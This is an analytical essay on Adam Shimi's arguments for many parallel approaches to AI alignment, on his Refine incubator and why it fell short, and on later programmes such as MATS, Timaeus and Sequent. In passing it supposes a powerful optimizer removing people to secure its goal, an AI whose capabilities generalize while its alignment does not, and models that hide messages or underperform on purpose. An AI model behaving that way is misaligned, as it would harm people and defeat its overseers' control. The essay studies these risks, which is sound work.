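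The examples are plausible, but Shimi also needs the premise that alignment is a hard problem where the evidence is dispersed, so that no single trick is enough. He asserts this without supporting it. The variety of research agendas can't settle it, since researchers might be scattered because the evidence is scattered, or because nobody has yet found where it is concentrated. His list of alignment's unusual difficulties, such as the lack of direct access to the systems in question, does suggest that evidence is hard to get, but not that it is dispersed.

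Dispersed evidence also creates a problem for Shimi's ranking of the levels. "Levels of Pluralism" implies that one researcher should mix many methods when evidence is dispersed, as Currie's historical scientists do. Shimi ranked this individual pluralism lower because he expected many problems to have some rich streams of evidence. If alignment is an exception, the field may need researchers who mix methods at least as much as it needs a variety of specialists.

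He could reply that people can't easily change their shapes of mind, so it takes a group to cover the many approaches. But people can acquire education and knowledge, and Shimi himself recommended "framing exercises" for learning to see a problem differently. With Refine, he was about to face the practical question of how much of this a person can learn in a few months.

A commenter on "Productive Mistakes" expected most worlds where alignment goes well to have a variety of approaches, but worried about pursuing variety too directly. The commenter called this "Do(increase variety)", using notation from the study of causation that distinguishes bringing something about from observing it. Good researchers who think in a principled way may well reach different ideas. Asking them to be different may instead lead people to give up principled thinking too early and produce "wacky approaches", which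 the commenter admitted to having sometimes done. The commenter still wanted places that support new approaches, since in 2022 it was much easier to work on existing ideas. But the commenter couldn't work out what to aim for, because neither a full solution nor a wacky long shot seemed the right target.

### Unbounded atomic optimization

Shimi had a partial answer to that question. He used unbounded atomic optimization (UAO), his abstract statement of the alignment problem, to vary the framing of alignment without "Avoiding The Hard Bit". In Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), "optimization" means physically pushing the world toward some set of states, not searching inside a computer. "Atomic" means that nobody can in practice interrupt it. The term comes from distributed computing, where other processes can never observe an atomic operation half finished.

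Researchers make the problem concrete by specifying what does the optimizing. In one scenario, an AI improves itself so fast that people have no time to react. The researcher Andrew Critch instead worried about the whole economy, where competition pushes companies to automate more and more, and stopping them would require an agreement that almost everybody has a reason to break. Researchers working on the first scenario would study how a single program keeps its goals while it changes, while those working on the second would study competition and coordination. Both groups are still dealing with an impact that has no known limit and that nobody can stop.

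Researchers can also draw some conclusions before they fill in any details. Shimi imagines a request to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the output at the time. The target is modest, but if the request is also to reach it with near certainty and never fall below it again, a sufficiently powerful optimizer has a reason to remove whatever might interfere, including people. This argument applies to both a neural network and an imitation of the human brain.

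Conjecture admits that a general description leaves researchers with less to work on, and compares this to programming, where more general types of data allow fewer operations. Shimi therefore wants researchers to add assumptions, but he warns that they may end up with a far easier case or a completely different problem. He thinks this happens when people anchor alignment in machine learning and solve problems whose limits are known. Researchers can check agendas against his abstraction to rule out those that address the wrong question, but it can't show which of the remaining agendas will produce good mistakes.

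One reader found the idea useful but disliked the name "atomic". People asked what it meant, and the reader had to explain that it meant "uninterruptible", so it was simpler to use that word from the start. This seems right, especially since Shimi needed a footnote to explain that "atomic" doesn't mean small.

In another reply, a commenter disputed Shimi's claim that MIRI's early mathematical work assumed a hand-written program just good enough to start improving itself. The commenter argued that this kind of research, called agent foundations, needs no assumption about how people will build the first advanced AI, because its purpose is to clarify the concepts people use to think about agents. Shimi answered that the self-improvement scenario had probably still influenced which questions MIRI asked, but he allowed that the commenter probably knew better and that he himself could be totally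 wrong. The objection requires little change to his scheme, which already had a place for research that stays at the abstract level. He put Wentworth's work there, and agent foundations could also go there.

The most serious objection, which Shimi raised himself, is that UAO assumes alignment is hard. Some people expect AI systems to gain power slowly enough for developers to notice and correct problems in one system before building the next, in which case the optimization would not be atomic. Shimi says this seems to him more like wishful thinking than an argument. But if they are right, developers could learn by trial and error on a single approach, and his case for many approaches would be much less urgent.

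### Agendas that fail for the same reason

In a post on 12 July 2022, Soares agreed with Shimi that alignment was hard and that no existing plan was good enough, but he was much less impressed by the variety of plans. He worried that an AI's abilities would suddenly begin to work across many new domains while its alignment did not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn" and compared it to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped humans to have offspring, and humans then became clever and invented birth control.

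He went through more than a dozen plans and thought most of them wouldn't solve this problem even if they succeeded on their own terms. Eliciting latent knowledge failed this test because the system that reports on the AI's concepts might become unable to read them just when the AI's abilities take off. Natural abstractions passed, since a reliable way to identify an AI's concepts would solve a large part of the problem. But Soares didn't believe Wentworth's key hypothesis, and was sorry that Wentworth was by then mostly working on something else. He wrote most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them in important ways.

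Shimi and Soares therefore want different things from an agenda that they both expect to fail. Shimi is satisfied if it leaves behind tools or makes a disagreement clearer. Soares wants it to aim at the hard part, so that if he is wrong and it succeeds, its success will matter. Shimi does ask for some of this, since he says the researchers he discusses all understand how dangerous unbounded optimization is, but a researcher can understand that danger and still work on something that doesn't reduce it.

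Soares thought that most agendas would fail together. If a sharp left turn defeats every method that relies on gradual training, ten researchers using such methods are hardly better than one. But he wrote that if a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas" looked as good to him as natural abstractions did, with two hundred people pursuing them, he would start to think the odds might be in humanity's favour. He doesn't give these probabilities himself, but a hundred agendas that each have a 1 per cent chance of success and fail independently give about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, which supports his view. He also thought it was nice to have some people trying to get around the hard part, provided that enough others were attacking it. He summed up his fear as "death by problem not assailed", since in 2022 he saw very few people attacking the hard part.

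Shimi knew of this criticism when he wrote about UAO, and he stressed how much alignment researchers agree on despite their debates. As evidence he quoted Wentworth, who said after a conversation with Hubinger that they would rank the good proposals very differently but basically agree on which had any hope at all. Soares's verdicts suggest that this agreement was limited, because he thought Wentworth's agenda aimed at the hard part and Hubinger's made no progress on it.

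### Looking for a proof that alignment is impossible

All of these people assumed that alignment has a solution, or at least worked as if it did. A commenter on "Productive Mistakes" thought that a community that assumes this should have "at least a few oddballs" trying to prove the opposite, because otherwise its mix of research bets is skewed. Gödel is again the example, as a partial outsider who proved that others were looking for something that doesn't exist. The commenter added that a start-up pursuing a hopeless idea hurts only a few people, whereas a mistake about alignment could kill everyone. According to the commenter, Shimi later said in private that he was very open to such arguments, and sent a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

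This is a good addition to Shimi's case, and it fits his remark that researchers in computational complexity have learned more from studying why problems are hard than from waiting for clean solutions. It would also change the field's purpose, because a convincing proof would be a reason not to build such systems at all. But impossibility proofs usually leave weaker goals achievable. One of the commenter's examples is the theorem that no database spread over several computers can guarantee up-to-date answers, a response to every request, and continued operation when the network breaks, all at once. Engineers still build such databases and decide which guarantee to weaken. Another example is the proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, which people now solve numerically to any accuracy they need. A proof about alignment might likewise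 rule out a perfect guarantee and leave researchers to argue about how weak a guarantee would still be safe.

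## Refine, the attempt to produce new agendas, and what Shimi concluded from it

Shimi wanted more agendas. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he explained why he thought the field produced so few people who would create them, and described Refine, the incubator he had designed in response.

### Why newcomers joined existing agendas

Most people who entered conceptual research learned it from someone who already had an agenda. Shimi accepted that this had many benefits, but he thought newcomers also absorbed their mentor's "ontological commitments", the basic assumptions about what the problem consists of, and then found it hard to look for a very different approach.

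He also thought people misjudged what the work required. Some believed they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi replied that the field had more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas were enough to start, and that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy. But people who started alone got almost no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum, and newcomers usually didn't know anyone they could ask.

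The best-known training programme at the time was SERI MATS, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran in Berkeley. It paired newcomers with established researchers such as Hubinger and Wentworth, and asked applicants to answer selection questions specific to each mentor (SERI, 2022). Shimi called this an "accelerated PhD" for existing agendas. The programme fits his diagnosis, but the diagnosis is hard to check. If Wentworth's students end up thinking like him, he may have shaped them, or they may have applied to him because they already thought that way.

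Shimi was more sympathetic to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brought researchers from other disciplines into contact with alignment. It aimed for variety, but in his view not necessarily for new alignment researchers or new approaches. He hoped to recruit later Refine groups from its fellows.

### How Refine worked

Shimi modelled Refine on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator. It ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's London office. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, funded it. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Shimi looked above all for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for unusual ideas and framings, and then for an understanding of alignment.

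He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before the programme began, participants read posts by Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and Soares, who disagree about what the alignment problem is. The first week covered the history and philosophy of science, including productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance and pluralism. In the second week, participants studied a map of conceptual alignment research and Shimi's idea of unbounded atomic optimization.

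They spent the other ten weeks generating and criticizing ideas. A participant proposed an idea and discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw a clear and relevant way to extend it, the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Otherwise, the participant wrote the idea up and started on something else.

Shimi was the only mentor. He wanted the mentor to be a generalist who could see the value and the faults of almost any approach without steering people toward a particular one. Five established researchers, Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar, each agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether it excited them. Shimi had kept established researchers out of the mentoring to protect unusual ideas, but he still relied on them as judges, and four of the five had well-known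 agendas of their own. They could probably tell whether an idea was new, but it is less clear that a really different one would have excited them.

### None out of five

Shimi's target was to create more researchers like Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy, with their own radically different agendas. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, which Conjecture published on 24 November 2022, he reported where the five participants stood:

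- Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still building a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping the research community grow.
- One wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

He scored this as 0 out of 5 and wrote that, on the original measure, the pilot had failed.

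The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. The posts listed on the forum's *Refine* page include a proposal by Bricman for tying an AI's internal representations to human ones. Others record their authors learning the field, such as Shen's guide for newcomers and a post called "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". In the exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

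The unanimous survey is weak evidence because it had only five respondents, who had just spent three months working closely with the organizer. They also had to guess what they would have done otherwise. Shimi gave more weight to several alignment researchers who said the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. He admitted that some feedback was negative, but argued that praise from such a negative field counts for a lot. Some participants were already working on alignment when they arrived, though, so they may have had part of that understanding from the start. Conjecture did not report the five judges' individual verdicts.

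The result of zero out of five is also weak evidence. If each participant independently had a 10 per cent chance of leaving with a radically new agenda, all five would still fail about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). With a 20 per cent chance each, they would all fail about a third of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the result rules out only success rates above about 45 per cent. The pilot therefore provides no way to distinguish a useless programme from one that succeeded with one participant in ten, which would have been remarkably productive for a field with about five well-known conceptual agendas.

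Refine had no comparison group, either. When a reader asked whether other programmes for conceptual researchers had published statistics, Shimi knew of none. The time limit also matters, because an agenda that looks like a small variation after three months may look quite different after three years. The researchers he took as models had worked on alignment for years.

### What Shimi would have changed

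Shimi blamed the result on a "lack of optimization", beginning with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, and by rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning well. The applicants were alike in many ways as a result, and he thought Refine never had any chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS had brought together a more varied group, but even it struggled to attract social scientists.

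He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to work on conceptual alignment immediately, could cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, could generate their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants scored well on these traits overall, but each had at least one to improve.

His last complaint was about the programme's structure. Participants had mostly discussed Shimi's own concepts and received feedback on their ideas. He now thought they should have started with explicit exercises, a broad tour of existing research, and trying to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment. They came to understand the problem deeply, but too late, and the mentor spent much of the time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

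All of this is plausible, but one cohort can't show which fault mattered, or whether fixing them all would have been enough. The remedies also conflict. A sociologist who had never thought about AI would need more teaching than Shimi's participants did, and more teaching gives newcomers more of the field's assumptions. A generalist mentor doesn't entirely avoid this, since Refine's participants spent much of their time on Shimi's way of stating the alignment problem. He could answer that someone who has seen five conflicting views is freer than someone trained in one of them. That seems right, but Refine provides little evidence for it.

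### Doubts about the target

Shimi also came to doubt that producing new researchers with new agendas was the right goal. He became suspicious of goals this "instrumental", which matter only because they might lead to something else. He wrote that the hard part of alignment is finding out what concretely needs to be done and who is best suited to do it. Training new researchers leaves those questions to the next generation.

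He didn't think this was always a mistake. With plenty of time before advanced AI arrived, the benefits of training could compound. Even with little time, passing the problem on might be the best choice for someone with no plan. But Shimi thought he had one, since his epistemology team was studying why alignment is hard and how to deal with that. He considered this work completely neglected, and believed he was worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew. When he conceived Refine, people outside America had no in-person programme to join, but the programmes around him had grown since then.

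This conclusion is about how Shimi should spend his time, and partly about whether the field should rely on training. He did not say that alignment needed fewer approaches or that parallel lines of research were no longer worthwhile. Someone could think the field needs twenty agendas and still doubt that a three-month course is the way to get them. The retrospective does weaken one part of his earlier case, because he had treated increasing the number and variety of researchers as a fairly direct way to make progress.

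His alternative was also uncertain. Shimi was giving up a programme with one poor result to pursue epistemological research, and a day earlier his employer, Conjecture, had published a harsh assessment of its own work in that area.

A commenter who had asked Shimi about Refine, probably in 2023, reported in 2024 that Shimi thought the retrospective said most of what there was to say. In October 2024 he co-wrote The Compendium with Leahy, Alfour and two others. It argues that the race to build AI more capable than people threatens human extinction, and that existing technical work on safety is nowhere near enough to prevent this. Its main proposal is to stop the race. This is compatible with wanting more agendas, but makes their number secondary, since none is likely to be ready if the race continues.

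### Whether other programmes would fill the gap

One reason Shimi gave for ending Refine was that MATS was doing well and seemed open to some of his ideas. A commenter on the retrospective doubted that MATS could replace Refine. MATS matched each participant with a mentor, did not particularly encourage them to develop their own agendas, and recruited almost entirely from the same communities. The commenter asked whether somebody should build a "Refine 2.0".

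Shimi answered that he had told the MATS organizers about productive mistakes and how messy scientific progress usually is, and expected them to use some of this. He thought the main thing MATS would not do was reach people with very different backgrounds, and that PIBBSS might reach them. Another commenter, who had been in the 2021–22 MATS pilot, remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than the later programme.

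In April 2023 somebody who wanted MATS to change its curriculum published an open letter. In the letter and the discussion under it, the writer quoted Shimi's call for far more conceptual approaches and disagreed with it. The writer thought that, with limited resources and little time, five to seven approaches or even fewer would be best, and that most effort should go into developing the existing ones. On this view each approach captures part of what people value, so a handful applied together would cover nearly all of it. One of the MATS organizers replied that the programme did not endorse "maximizing originality", and that good original research also needs broad interdisciplinary knowledge, deep technical knowledge and careful thinking about how one knows things. But the organizer was closer to Shimi than the letter-writer was, because the organizer saw some chance that the field would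 need radically new paradigms. MATS was also planning workshops on originality for that summer.

To arrive at the number, the letter-writer assumes that the existing approaches are roughly sound and complement each other. Shimi's first premise was that none of them was good enough, so the two disagree more about whether anyone had yet found an approach worth assigning researchers to than about how to divide the researchers.

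In 2024, Kidd published *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which reported what MATS had learned from 31 interviews about the field's hiring and funding. Funders said they preferred proposals on a few promising directions to many speculative agendas. Critics in the comments feared that a programme designed to meet this demand would reinforce it. One imagined a field with 10,000 researchers studying the internal workings of neural networks and ten working on agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs and money would be in the larger group, but that wouldn't show that the larger group was right. MATS replied that few mentors, jobs or grants were available for theoretical work, and that misleading newcomers about this would help nobody.

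A commenter in the same discussion agreed that three months was clearly too short, but thought it harsh to count only radically new directions, because even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce one. Variations on current approaches would be the most common kind of success. Another participant in the discussion suggested asking whether established researchers thought people were well on their way to a promising new direction. This would have been a better measure for a three-month pilot, because it can distinguish between programmes that would all score zero on Shimi's measure, but it also gives established researchers even more influence over what counts as new. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 outside assessment of Conjecture, repeats Shimi's negative verdict but adds no separate evidence, since it relies on his retrospective.

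### What two of the participants did next

Leake, a member of the cohort, founded Orthogonal, an independent organization for agent foundations research. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that the organization largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk and wanted to communicate with MIRI about research and strategy. This is more than Shimi could count in November 2022, but Orthogonal belongs to one of the oldest traditions in the field, so it doesn't clearly meet his standard of a radically different agenda.

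Gietelink Oldenziel became one of the three core team members at Timaeus. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) said that Timaeus would begin by working on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, and using it to study how structure forms inside a model during training. This approach differed from all the best-known conceptual agendas of 2022, so it is a better candidate for what Shimi wanted. But Refine deserves little of the credit, because Gietelink Oldenziel's role was strategy and outreach, and others had developed the mathematics.

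Timaeus also complicates Shimi's claim that mentorship makes it hard for researchers to change their view of the problem. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had gone through MATS under Hubinger, as Timaeus noted when it introduced its team, yet Timaeus has a different agenda. One case doesn't refute Shimi's claim, but it shows that an apprentice can leave a mentor's agenda within about a year.

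### Many agendas, with few people on most of them

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes dozens of agendas and estimates how many people work on many of them. The estimates are rough, since its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the differences are large. The review lists more than 500 full-time researchers on "iterative alignment", or adjusting a model's outputs through training. It lists between one and ten on Wentworth's natural abstractions, the same on the successor to Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge, and three on Kosoy's agenda. The estimates for Wentworth's and Christiano's lines of work are consistent with Thomas and Eli's counts from 2022, so both had survived without clearly growing much.

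A long list also overstates the variety that Shimi cared about. Many entries are tests for a particular danger in current language models, such as hidden messages or deliberate underperformance. In the terms of "Levels of Pluralism", these tests differ in approach but largely share an operationalization, since the problem in each case is how to make today's models safe.

Training seems to have shifted further toward what employers need. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to learn how programmes like its own could better prepare people for jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes strong pipelines for young technical researchers and a shortage of senior people to mentor them. Shimi had worried about this shortage in 2022, and saw generalist mentors as a way to avoid overusing the few conceptual researchers.

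Theorists did gain places to meet. ILIAD's *Announcing* invited 150 to 200 people to an August 2026 conference in Berkeley, where researchers in singular learning theory, agent foundations, debate between AI systems and several other subjects could propose and lead sessions.

The most ambitious attempt at variety began in June 2026, when researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a nonprofit called Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described its plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Sequent accepts that any of the bets could fail, but hopes that even one success would increase confidence in the safety of AI far more capable than humans. It says that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", and it gives its research directors substantial autonomy to avoid the same problem internally. It also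 expects work on one bet to help with others. For example, learning theory might show when in training developers can best influence a model, while research on supervising AI might show what to train it to do.

This is close to what Shimi argued for in 2022, but he took newcomers, kept them away from established mentors and hoped new agendas would appear, while Sequent gathers experienced people who already have agendas. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and an initial $100–150 million. It does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that this may reduce their opportunities. It has asked for ideas on how the field could make room for younger researchers with their own agendas.
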